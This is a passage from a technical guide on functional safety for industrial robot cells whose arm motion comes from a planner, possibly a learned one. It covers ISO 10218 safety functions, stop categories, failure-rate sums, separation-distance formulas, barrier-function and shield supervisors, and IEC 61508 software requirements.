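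According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 does not let the robot manufacturer use a risk assessment to justify a level lower than the one in Annex C. This makes sense because the manufacturer doesn't know what the arm will do. The integrator knows whether it will carry a small but harmful load or a large but harmless one. The introduction to Part 2 gives the examples of a hot metal bolt and a box of paper tissues.

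In the example cell, the default for the stop at the opening is PL d, which matches the risk graph result. Departing from the default would take more paperwork and would probably not give a lower level, because the metal parts are sharp and the arm is fast. With three people around the bin, the risk graph gave PL e, so an integrator who adopted the default would have to explain why PL d was enough.

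The table lists the functions that matter most for planned motion. The levels for the emergency stop, protective stop and reduced speed are the defaults that IBF Solutions reproduces from the published Part 2. The others come from Nelson Shea's list for the 2022 draft of Part 1, so the published Part 1 may differ.

| Safety function | Purpose | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous functions when someone presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
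| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device covers | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Normal stop | Brings the machine to rest in ordinary use, as at the end of a shift | PL a |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the arm at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Monitored speed | Keeps the arm below a speed that the integrator sets | PL d |
| Software-based limits | Confine the axes or the arm to a set space | PL d |
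| Monitored standstill | Keeps a stationary arm stationary while its motors have power | PL d |
| Restart interlock | Prevents movement from resuming by itself after a stop | PL b |
| Reset | Releases the interlock | PL a |

### How the three stop categories affect a path

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that differ in what happens to the motor power. They are unrelated to the architecture categories of ISO 13849-1.

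In a category 0 stop, the safety function removes power immediately and the brakes bring the arm to rest. The controller no longer steers the arm, so the arm can leave its planned path. Suppose the planned path has the shoulder and wrist both turning at 1 radian per second. The shoulder carries more weight and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, turning another 0.15 radians, while the wrist stops in 0.1 seconds after turning 0.05. The wrist ends up 0.1 radians short of its planned position for that shoulder angle. If the gripped part extends 30 centimetres beyond the wrist, its end is 3 centimetres off the path. In a deep bin, that can be enough to hit the wall, even though the planner checked every posture on the path for collisions.

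A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the controller slows the arm down, and removes the power once the arm is at rest. The controller can keep the arm on its path q(s) as it slows by changing only the timing s(t) of the trajectory q(s(t)), so that s comes smoothly to a halt. The arm then passes only through postures that the planner checked. An arm that slows from 2 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.4 seconds to stop and travels 40 centimetres. During that time, the safety function depends on the drives braking, so the safety-related part of the controller has to supervise the deceleration or cut the power after a fixed time.

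A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the arm in place. This reduces brake wear and lets the arm restart sooner. However, the arm will still follow any new target it receives, so it needs monitored standstill if people rely on it to stay still.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The emergency stop lets a person stop the machine when they see something going wrong. It must end with power removed, so stop categories 0 and 1 are allowed and category 2 is not. Its default is PL c, down from PL d with category 3 architecture in the 2011 edition. It is a backup, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and the scanner should already have acted. Nobody can predict how often people will press the button, so IEC leaves the demand mode of an emergency stop undefined and has engineers evaluate it in the mode that applies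 to the machine's other safety functions. An emergency stop ends the planner's task. People may have to free someone or move the arm by hand, and the planner should not assume that the gripper still holds a part.

A device such as the scanner triggers a protective stop, which cuts the motor power in the example cell. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, part of a robot manual, defines the safe state as a category 0 or 1 stop that removes drive power. The robot enters this state when it exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault in its safety system. A protective stop can also leave the drives powered. Under European machinery law, this is an operational stop, and the machine must monitor it. A table from the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing (2025) pairs that requirement with the protective stop clause of Part 1.

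The normal stop is new to ISO 10218 as a safety function. IBF Solutions says it can be used at the end of a shift and should halt the machine without, for example, dropping the load. It is also meant to keep people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. The controller can stop the arm on its path with the gripper closed, and the planner can resume the task later. Because the normal stop is rated only PL a, the lowest grade, nobody should rely on it alone when approaching the arm.

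Resuming after a stop is riskier for computed motion than for a taught program. A trajectory assigns a position to every instant, so if the planning computer keeps counting time while the arm stands still for four minutes, the next target it sends may be at the other end of the cell, and the arm will try to jump there. The controller therefore has to discard the old trajectory or restart it from the arm's actual posture. If the bin was refilled during the stop, a path that was free of collisions before may now run through metal parts, so the planner needs a new depth image before the arm moves. The restart interlock and the reset button outside the fence, rather than these planning steps, protect the worker, who is outside by then, by keeping the arm still whatever motion the planner has queued.

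### Limits on speed, space and standstill

A speed limit in ISO 10218 is usually monitored. The safety-related part of the controller measures the speed and triggers a stop if it exceeds the limit, but does not slow the planned motion. If the planner requests 2 m/s under a 1 m/s limit, the arm stops, and stops again each time the planner repeats the request. The planner can avoid this by taking at least twice as long over the same path, plus a small margin so that fluctuations in speed don't trip the monitor. The planner's own speed setting is for production, and the monitor still protects people if that setting is wrong.

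The best-known limit is reduced speed, at most 250 millimetres per second, which applies when a person near the arm moves it by hand control, for instance to teach a program. KEBA welcomes the new edition's clear statement that controllers must safely monitor this speed on all but the weakest robots. The limit normally applies to the tool centre point, a reference point that the integrator defines at the gripper. When the wrist turns quickly, the end of a long workpiece can move at several times the speed of a tool centre point near the wrist axis. Near certain postures, called singularities, the joints must turn very fast to move the tool even slowly, so a planner that draws a straight line through such a posture can make the elbow swing quickly while the tool barely moves. Part 1 has separate clauses on singularities and on setting the tool centre point, and an integrator who relies on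 a speed limit should check where on the arm the robot measures speed.

Limits on axes and space keep the arm out of places where people may be. Mechanical limits are solid stops that halt the arm whatever motion the planner has commanded. Electromechanical limits use switches that cut the motion when a joint passes a set angle. Software-based limits do the same using the measured joint angles, and can define shapes such as a vertical plane in front of the opening. If the limit triggers a stop when the arm reaches the plane, the arm comes to rest beyond it. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the 40 centimetres of braking given above, the overshoot is 60 centimetres. The integrator has to set the plane that much further inside the fence, or add a speed limit to shorten the overshoot.

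The planner needs its own copy of these limits, set slightly tighter, so that it doesn't keep planning paths that end in a stop. A mistake in this copy wastes production time but does not endanger anyone. Nelson Shea lists dynamic limits, which change during the cycle, as optional and at only PL a. A function that depends on such a limit to protect the worker could not be rated above PL a on that basis, and a planner that chose which limit was active would become part of the function.

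Monitored standstill lets a person approach an arm while its motors are live. The safety-related part of the controller monitors the joint positions and removes power if any joint moves by more than a small tolerance. The planner may keep computing the next path, but if it sends the path too early, the arm moves only by the tolerance plus its stopping distance. KANBrief notes that the final drafts of the new edition no longer listed a monitored stop among the functions for work alongside people, because many ordinary cells also need one to prevent an unintended start. Those functions are now hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring (where the required distance depends on how fast the arm can stop), and power and force limiting, which keeps contact below the level that causes injury.

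### Class I and Class II robots

The 2025 edition requires only PL b or SIL 1 for safety functions on very weak robots, which it calls Class I. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a robot is in Class I if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms, its tool centre point can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and it can press with no more than 50 newtons. Every other robot is in Class II.

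Whether a robot is in Class I depends on what it can do with no limiting function active. This is close to the worst-command test, because a planner cannot make the arm exceed what its motors can do. A 10-kilogram mass has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at 250 millimetres per second and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. The example arm is far outside Class I, and a software limit of 250 millimetres per second would not bring it into the class.

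The 50-newton figure draws on a University of Mainz study of pain thresholds. According to Ferraro and colleagues at Italy's workplace accident insurer, it is below the pain threshold for every part of the body tested. Manufacturers have to measure the force by a method in the standard. Ferraro and colleagues found that this method mentions contact areas of both 0.5 and 1 square centimetre, and they asked for clarification.

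The classification covers the bare arm. A Class I robot that holds a blade or a hot part can still cause a serious injury, and an integrator may then need PL d for a stop that the robot provides only at PL b. Ferraro and colleagues describe a case where the robot's stop at PL b and the gripper's stop at PL c together form one protective stop. Without failure rates, the combination reaches PL b at most. The integrator can add an external safety function that stops the arm independently, for instance with contactors (heavy-duty relays) that cut its power, or use a robot whose own stop has a higher PL. The robot's architecture limits the PL it can reach. A design in category B, the most basic, can reach at most PL b, and one in category 1 at most PL c. Adding self-checks or a second channel can raise this to PL d or even PL e.

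### Adding up the failure rates

Once the integrator knows the required level, the next step is to check whether the chosen devices reach it together. The stop at the opening fails if the scanner, the safety controller or the drive cut-off fails dangerously, so their failure rates add up. With plausible figures from the data sheets:

| Subsystem | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
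| Safety controller | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drive cut-off | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole function | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is within the PL d and SIL 2 range and below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It amounts to one dangerous failure in 5 million hours, or about 570 years of continuous operation. A company running a thousand such cells continuously should expect one or two of these failures a year.

The robot can contribute more to the total PFH. Universal Robots gives a PFH of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its safety functions and tells integrators to add the values for any external device. If that figure replaces the drive cut-off's, the total could be as high as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which still satisfies ISO 10218 without a category 3 architecture. If the robot's PFH were 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, the total would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The function would still be in the PL d range, but it would need a category 3 architecture to satisfy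 the standard.

Under ISO 13849-1, a safety function can have no higher performance level (PL) than its lowest-rated subsystem, however low its total PFH. This is because the level also covers qualities that the PFH leaves out, such as how the maker developed the software. If the safety controller were only PL c, the stop would be PL c even with a total PFH of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. When makers state only performance levels, a table in the standard gives the combined level. Three subsystems at PL d give PL d, and four give PL c.

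The sum covers random hardware failures but not systematic ones. For example, suppose the integrator measures the stopping distance with a 2-kilogram gripper and the owner later fits a 6-kilogram one. The arm takes longer to stop and can reach the worker, even though the scanner, the controller and the drive cut-off all work as designed and the PFH is still 2.0 × 10⁻⁷.

If the planner is the protection, as in the version of the cell where it alone steers the arm around the worker, the same sum can be badly misleading. An engineer can look up failure rates for the cameras, the computer and its power supply, and may get a total in the PL d range. The planning software adds nothing to this total, because a definition of "failure" that IEC uses does not apply to items that consist only of software. The total would then cover a computer breakdown, but not a planner that steers the arm into the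 worker while the computer is working normally.

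## Guarding a planner with independent safety functions

Integrators usually avoid having to rate the planning software by assigning protection to a separate safety system. The planner may request any motion, but the safety system compares a few measured quantities, such as joint speeds or the distance to the nearest person, with fixed limits and stops the arm if a value passes its limit. Because the safety system does not assess the path, it can be far simpler than the planner. Engineers can specify the comparisons completely and test them on both sides of each limit. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an architecture that tolerates a failure without losing safety is also preferable to improving the AI alone.

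### Safety functions in the motor drives

The arm carries out every plan by supplying current to its six motors, so the drives that supply the current are a good place to enforce limits. IEC 61800-5-2, the functional safety standard for variable-speed drives, defines a set of functions that drive makers can build in. Safe torque off (STO) blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors, so the motor cannot produce torque. STO does not brake the motor, so an arm also needs mechanical brakes for a category 0 stop. Safe operating stop (SOS) provides monitored standstill for a single motor, and safely limited speed (SLS) checks that the motor stays below a set speed. If either check fails, the drive stops the motor, usually ending in STO.

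| Drive function | What happens if the planner sends a new target |
|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Nothing, because the motor has no torque |
| Safe operating stop | The joint moves by the tolerance plus its stopping distance, then loses power |
| Safely limited speed | The joint follows the target up to the speed limit, then stops |

These functions monitor one motor at a time, but the danger usually comes from the tool. If the base joint turns at 0.5 radians per second, a gripper 1.5 metres from its axis moves at 0.75 metres per second, but a gripper half a metre away moves at only 0.25. To hold the tool to 250 millimetres per second at full reach with SLS alone, the integrator would have to limit the base joint to about 0.17 radians per second, and lower still to allow for the motion of the other five joints. The arm would then be slow even when the gripper is close to the base axis. Robot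 makers therefore compute the tool speed from all six joint angles in the safety-related part of the robot controller, and use the drive functions to stop the arm.

In IEC 61800-5-2, SSM means "safe speed monitor", a signal that a motor is below a set speed, but in robot standards it means "speed and separation monitoring".

### What independence requires

If the monitoring program ran on the planning computer, a long path search could take processor time that the monitor needed, and a programming error could overwrite the monitor's memory. Most integrators use a safety controller with its own processors, usually two that compare results and stop the arm when they disagree. IEC 61508 allows both programs on one computer if the developer shows that they cannot interfere with each other's memory or timing, but this is hard to show for the operating system and graphics software that a learned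 planner needs. A shared power supply matters less because safe torque off (STO) needs a live signal to permit torque. If the supply fails, the signal disappears and the arm stops. However, a voltage surge could damage both computers, and the designer has to rule this out separately.

Shared sensors can also undermine independence. The planner's depth camera points into the bin, and the safety function needs its own rated sensor to detect people. A shared encoder, which measures a motor's angle, is easier to overlook. The planner, the drive and the monitor may all use the same one. If its mounting slips by 5 degrees on the base joint, a gripper 1.5 metres out is about 13 centimetres from the position all three calculate. A second encoder on the far side of the gearbox reveals the error.

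The limits are data that somebody can change. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and found that Part 2 now has detailed requirements for these parameters, including a checksum, verification of the configuration and protection against unauthorized changes. A checksum is a number computed from all the settings, so a change to any one of them almost certainly changes it. A matching checksum shows that the settings are the ones the integrator validated, but not that those settings were right.

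A planner can affect a safety function through the parameters it supplies. For example, a planner might identify each part and send its weight to the robot controller, which uses it to calculate the stopping distance. If the planner sends 2 kilograms for a 6-kilogram part, the calculated distance is too short. Using the weight of the heaviest possible part in every safety calculation removes this dependence but slows the robot somewhat.

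The scanner, the safety controller and the drives also have to exchange messages, often over the same cable that carries the planner's targets. Safety protocols allow this by adding a sequence number, an address, a checksum and a time limit to each message, so the receiver can detect messages that are lost, late, altered or misdirected and stop the arm. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 2 sets requirements for safe communication and sorts networks into three categories. It also requires an assessment of cyber threats, since an intruder who can change a speed limit can defeat a monitor that is working correctly. The time limit on messages affects the layout of the cell, because a worker and an arm approaching each other at 1.6 and 1.0 metres per second come another 13 centimetres closer if the receiver waits 50 milliseconds for a missing message.

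### The protective separation distance

Unlike the scanner at the opening, which protects a fixed area, speed and separation monitoring protects a distance that moves with the arm. The arm can therefore keep working at the far end of the bin while somebody stands at the near end. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) assigns the monitoring to external observer systems, which fits the requirement for independence. The formula for this distance first appeared in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that it is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is binding.

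The formula follows from adding up the movements that close the gap between a person and the arm. First comes the reaction time, when the sensors and controllers have not yet started the brakes, and the person and the arm both keep moving. While the arm brakes, the person still walks towards it. Whatever gap remains at the end has to cover errors in measurement and any part of the body that the sensor has missed. The distance at which the stop must begin is therefore

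S = vh × (Tr + Ts) + vr × Tr + Ss + C + Z

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| vh | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| vr | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1.0 m/s |
| Tr | Reaction time, until braking begins | 0.1 s |
| Ts | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.3 s |
| Ss | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance, by which a body part can pass the sensor's boundary before detection | 0.10 m |
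| Z | Uncertainty in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.06 m |

The values describe the example arm with a heavy gripper, so it brakes more gently than in the earlier stopping calculations. They give

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 1.05 m

The person's walking accounts for about 60 percent of the distance. Slowing the arm still shortens it, because the arm stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. In the next table, only the arm's speed changes, and the braking deceleration stays at about 3.3 metres per second squared.

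| Arm speed | Person's movement | Arm's movement | C and Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.16 m | 0.47 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | 1.05 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.16 m | 2.08 m |

The required separation distance depends on how fast a person is assumed to approach. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives 0.35 metres for an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second, assuming that people in its small workspace approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. At the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, with the other inputs unchanged, the distance is 0.53 metres.

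The required distance S also depends on the sensor. For light curtains, which detect anything that breaks a row of beams, ISO 13855 sets C at 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the diameter of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 therefore adds 128 millimetres. A scanner near the floor detects a worker's ankles, but the worker's hands may be far ahead of them, so the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 adds up to 1.2 metres for floor-level detection. With the full 1.2 metres, S in the example grows from 1.05 to 2.15 metres. The integrator needs a sensor that tracks the whole body to get the shorter distance.

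The formula also works in reverse, giving the highest speed permitted at the present distance d. If a is the braking deceleration,

vmax = √(vh² + (a × Tr)² + 2a × (d − C − Z)) − a × Tr − vh

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the same formula with C and Z merged into one allowance. In the example cell, it permits 1.0 metres per second at 1.05 metres, 0.57 at 0.70 metres and 0.29 at 0.50 metres. Below 0.32 metres the arm has to stand still. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule, a speed limit that rises linearly from zero at the edge of an inner field to full speed at the edge of an outer one. If the two edges in the example cell lie at 0.32 and 1.05 metres, this rule permits 0.50 metres per second at the midpoint and the formula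 permits 0.55, so the simpler rule is safe and only slightly slower.

### Allowing for the planner's next command

The distance is only right if vr is the highest speed that the arm can reach towards the person before braking begins, which can be much higher than the speed at the moment of measurement. Suppose the monitor measures 0.25 metres per second and accepts a distance of 0.47 metres just as the planner requests a fast swing towards the worker. An arm that accelerates at 10 metres per second squared reaches 1.25 metres per second within the 0.1-second reaction time. It then needs 0.375 seconds and 23 centimetres to stop, so the distance should have been 1.23 metres.

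One remedy is for a safety function to enforce a speed limit. If the limit is 0.25 metres per second and the speed monitor reacts within 10 milliseconds, the same burst reaches 0.35 metres per second before the brakes act. The integrator should then enter 0.35 in the formula, which raises the distance to 0.54 metres. The integrator cannot rely on the planner's own speed setting here either.

Another remedy is to base the safety calculation on the arm's current state instead of its plan. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes a "robot safety space", the volume that the arm, tool and workpiece could sweep through if a stop began at a given moment. Similar volumes in earlier work usually covered a whole planned trajectory, so they no longer applied once the planner changed its plan. A volume for the stop stays valid after such a change if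 the monitor recalculates it in every cycle and allows for how the arm could move during that cycle.

The separation distance S should keep its braking term, Ss, even when the planner is good at slowing the robot. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* neglects Ss because its framework is designed to keep the robot from having to stop. In the example, leaving it out would shorten S to 0.90 metres. A real stop would then use up the allowances for intrusion and measurement error, and the worker's safety would depend on the slowing software. The paper is stricter about the other terms, noting that under ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 the reaction times have to include validated worst-case execution times.

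### Back-up controllers, supervisors and barrier functions

Stopping is the simplest response to a dangerous command, but it interrupts the work. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes several ways to build conventional software around an AI component so that the machine can often keep working.

In the first arrangement, a detector switches to a back-up when something looks wrong. The back-up can be another controller or a power cut. In the example cell, the old search algorithm could take over from a learned planner whenever the depth image differs too much from the training images. Checking inputs is difficult because simple boundaries are unlikely to reveal gaps in high-dimensional training data. The network's own confidence is also unreliable, since a network can be confident and wrong. Checking the output is more direct, as it catches a bad command whether or not the input was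 unusual. In both cases, the switch has to happen while the back-up can still bring the arm to a safe state. Detecting a fast swing 10 centimetres from the worker is too late if the arm needs 15 centimetres to stop.

The text allows the detector to use AI if the developer can justify its independence from the main system. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran such a detector on an electric-motor production line, where two arms inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence and produced 108 motors. A neural network processed 3D laser measurements and estimated whether anything had entered the zones around the table. If it estimated that more than 0.1 percent of the inner zone was occupied, the arms stopped. If only the outer zone was occupied, they slowed to 70 percent of their speed. Kim and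 colleagues describe the detector as an uncertified research prototype. Its training raises the same doubts as a learned planner's would, and people's safety depends on the detector.

A supervisor, or "safety cage", leaves the AI in charge but limits its output. For each situation, conventional software computes a permitted range and cuts off anything outside it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple limits can restrict the AI component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which cancels the benefit of having it. In the example cell, a supervisor might limit the gripper to 250 millimetres per second and keep it at least 20 centimetres from every bin wall. Every planner would then produce much the same slow motion down the middle of the bin, and none could reach the parts in the corners.

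Limits on the output also fail for machines with inertia. Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from the bin wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It needs 15 centimetres to stop. A rule that only forbids touching the wall is still satisfied 5 centimetres away, when no command can prevent the impact. A barrier function includes the speed in the rule. For this case it can be

h = x − v² / (2a)

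where x is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the braking deceleration. As long as h is above zero, the arm can still stop in time. At 20 centimetres h is 5 centimetres. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to its size, for example by at most 10 × h per second, here 0.5 metres per second. At a constant speed h would shrink by 1 metre per second, so the filter overrides the planner and brakes at half the maximum deceleration. Far from the wall, h is large and the planner moves freely.

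According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, barrier methods guarantee that the system stays in its safe region for a limited worst-case control input. They are typically conservative because they do not actively steer the system back towards safer states. The text suggests using them as detectors that trigger a switch to a conventional stabilizing controller where one is available.

Parma and colleagues applied a barrier function to speed and separation monitoring. Their function predicts the smallest distance between person and arm during a worst-case stop and subtracts a margin of 25 centimetres. It uses the person's measured acceleration and updates 500 times a second. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements, an arm under the classical speed rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place path, about one every six minutes. With the barrier filter it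 completed 994, about one every 15 seconds.

The filter achieves part of its gain in output by pushing the arm off its path, where it could hit a fixture or confuse a worker. Parma and colleagues therefore built another version that can also slow the arm along the path and limits how far it deviates. Its average path error was 63 percent smaller than the first filter's in simulation and about half as large on a real arm. The barrier filter also has a safety drawback. It depends on a good estimate of acceleration from cameras, with the margin and the frequent updates to absorb errors, while the classical rule assumes that the person always walks straight at the robot and needs no such estimate.

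### Shields that keep a verified stop ready

A research group under Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich has developed a stricter form of supervisor, known as a shield. In every control cycle, the shield takes the next short piece of the planner's motion and adds the braking movement that would then bring the arm to a complete stop. It uses reachability analysis to calculate all the space the arm could occupy before it stops and all the space each part of a person's body could reach in the same time. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm executes the short piece. Otherwise, it carries out the braking movement that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

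The safety argument is a proof by induction. The arm starts at standstill, which is safe. Before each move, the shield verifies a safe stop from where the move will end. The arm therefore always has a safe stop available, whatever the planner requests next. A monitor that only measures the arm has to allow for the worst possible next command, but the shield controls which command goes through, so it only has to check that one.

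Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured how much such a shield reduces a robot's productivity. Cameras recorded six people as they each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes within reach of a stationary robot. In simulation, a robot then worked through a pick-and-place motion beside each of the 30 recordings. They compared how much of the motion the robot completed with the shield and with no safety function.

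| Method | Contact with people | Share of motion completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | Never while moving | 6.8% |
| Verified stop at the last possible moment | Never while moving | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, the group's newer method | Only below injury limits | 92.6% |

The 6.8 percent figure illustrates the warning about tight limits, since even the best planner would stand still almost all the time behind that fixed zone. A trial on a real arm gave results for the two shields similar to those from the recordings, 55.9 percent without contact and 93.7 percent with it, so making the recordings beside a stationary robot doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison much.

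The example cell could rely on the increase from 6.8 to 59.2 percent, but hardly on the last increase, because the arm can clamp a hand against the wall of a deep bin. The shield limits the energy of a sharp edge pressing on a clamped hand to 0.02 joules. If the moving parts have an effective mass of 10 kilograms, that corresponds to a speed of about 6 centimetres per second.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, put a shield around learned planners, which were neural policies trained on 50 human demonstrations per task. The robot carries out about 0.2 seconds of a policy's output before the policy generates more. The shield joins the small movements in this output into a smooth trajectory and, if it has to intervene, slows or stops the arm along that trajectory.

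Keeping the arm on its planned path matters more for a learned planner than for a search algorithm. A filter that pushes the arm aside can put it in a posture that no demonstration covered, and the planner may not recover from there. Slowing the arm could also create conditions that the demonstrations didn't cover. Römer and colleagues avoided this by leaving speed out of the planner's inputs, so that in any given posture the inputs are the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

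The experiments covered three tasks beside people or a stand-in, with 30 trials for each combination of task and policy. In the first task, the robot sorted red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. In the second, it took blocks from a person's hand, and in the third, it fed a printed face with a fork.

| Measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, average | 79% | 80% |
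| Time steps that broke a safety constraint | 56% | 0% |
| Trials completed without any violation | 0% | 80% |

Most of these violations would not have hurt anyone, because a time step counts as unsafe whenever contact was possible within the assumed limits and the arm was moving too fast for safe contact, even if the person was not in the way. On the sorting task, the arm completed 80 percent of the trials with the shield and 43 percent with a conventional barrier-function filter. Each check by the shield took 0.2 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run a thousand times a second.

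The same work reports less favorable results in simulation. Without a person-protection filter, the policies had a 91 percent success rate on three standard tasks when they drove the gripper directly. Converting their output into joint trajectories, which the shield requires, lowered this to 70 percent before the shield had stopped anything. With the shield on, the rate was between 69 and 72 percent. Römer and colleagues attribute the earlier loss mostly to small inaccuracies in the conversion, which hurt the task that needed the most precision. An integrator should therefore measure how much the conversion lowers the success rate, as well as how much the stops do.

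### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The trials were too short to show that the shield is dependable enough for a safety function. The robot ran 120 shielded trials, or about an hour in total if the other tasks took roughly half a minute each, as sorting did. By the rule of thumb for operating experience, an hour without a violation supports a rate no higher than about three per hour, while PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The claim that the shield is dependable enough therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise states that formal shields in general give guarantees for the modelled robot under explicit assumptions.

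Thumm and colleagues assume that the system knows where each person is to within a fixed error and delay, that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, and that the arm follows its trajectory, including the braking part, to within a fixed error. The version that permits contact also assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. The plain separation formula needs the first three assumptions too, so the example cell shows how the separation distance changes when one of them is wrong. Each row starts from the original distance of 1.05 metres and changes only one assumption.

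| Assumption | What happens instead | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| People approach at 1.6 m/s | A hand reaches out at 2.0 m/s | 0.16 m |
| Braking begins after 0.1 s | It begins after 0.2 s | 0.26 m |
| The arm brakes at 3.3 m/s² | It brakes at half that rate | 0.63 m |
| Positions are accurate to 6 cm | They are accurate to 16 cm | 0.10 m |

According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855 uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. A shield that applies 1.6 to every body part can underestimate how fast someone grabs for a falling object.

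Braking tends to matter most because weaker braking increases both the distance the arm travels and the time the person keeps walking. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a robot reacts 60 milliseconds late, brakes at only 1.2 metres per second squared and measures positions 10 centimetres less accurately. The required distance grows by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A robot 2.0 metres from a person, which was just far enough before, is then 0.86 metres too close. The paper recommends comparing such measurements, including their uncertainty, with validated limits rather than entering them in the formula as exact values. In the cell, the integrator could have the safety controller time every protective stop and keep the arm stopped if one takes longer than the validated maximum.

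The assumption about where people are is the hardest to secure. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, but a worker bent over a deep bin may be half hidden from any camera. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces the fixed error with a sphere around each predicted joint of the body. The sphere's size comes from past prediction errors and is set so that it contains the joint's true position with a chosen probability. The spheres grow at 2.0 metres per second between predictions. The method passes the spheres to SARA shield, and the paper describes how to use them to derive a bound on the PFH, which ISO 13849-1 requires.

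If the system made ten predictions a second and every miss were dangerous, it could miss only about three times in 100 billion predictions and still reach PL d. Most misses would be harmless, so the allowed miss rate is higher, but the developer has to show how much higher. The miss probability also holds only while conditions in the factory resemble the data used to estimate it.

Even when all these assumptions hold, a separation distance does not protect people from a part that flies out of the gripper, and stopping is safe only for machines that stay up without power. The proof also covers the method but not the program that carries it out, so the guarantee can still fail because of a coding error or a computer crash.

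An integrator can avoid this by running the shield on an ordinary computer and keeping certified speed and separation monitoring behind it. The certified function stops the arm at 1.05 metres whatever the shield does, so the shield can only make those stops less frequent or less abrupt. To let the arm work closer than that, the owner would have to rely on the shield, and its software would need the same grade as the function it replaced.

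## Meeting the software requirements when the planner carries the safety function

In the third version of the example cell, the owner has removed the separate monitoring function, and the planner alone steers the arm around the worker. This avoidance function replaces the stop at the opening, so it needs the same grade, PL d or SIL 2 for the refill task. Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets the rules for such software. According to IEC, it covers any software that forms part of a safety-related system and the tools developers use to build that software.

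According to the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a checklist for assessors, developers must treat all the software as safety-related unless the design keeps the other functions adequately independent of the safety functions. Without that independence, everything on the planning computer would have to meet SIL 2, including the operating system, the camera drivers and a screen of production figures as well as the planner. IEC 61508-3 also requires developers to keep the safety-related part of the software as small as practicable.

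### The software lifecycle

Part 3 divides development into phases, and developers check the result of each phase before they build on it. Engineers usually draw the phases as a V, with specification and design down the left side and testing up the right.

The work starts with a software safety requirements specification, which Lundteigen describes as the contract between the system requirements and the software design. Each requirement must be testable. For example, the specification might require that, within 100 milliseconds of a depth image that shows an object more than 7 centimetres wide inside the fence, the arm either follows a path that keeps the required distance from the object or begins to stop. "The planner shall avoid people" is too vague to test. The specification must also cover late or missing images, and how the software behaves during start-up, teaching, restart and maintenance.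 The 61508 Association advises assessors to concentrate on requirements about timing, interfaces, mathematical algorithms and complex logic, which make up most of a planner. It also warns them to look closely at any requirement that the developers have had to rewrite repeatedly.

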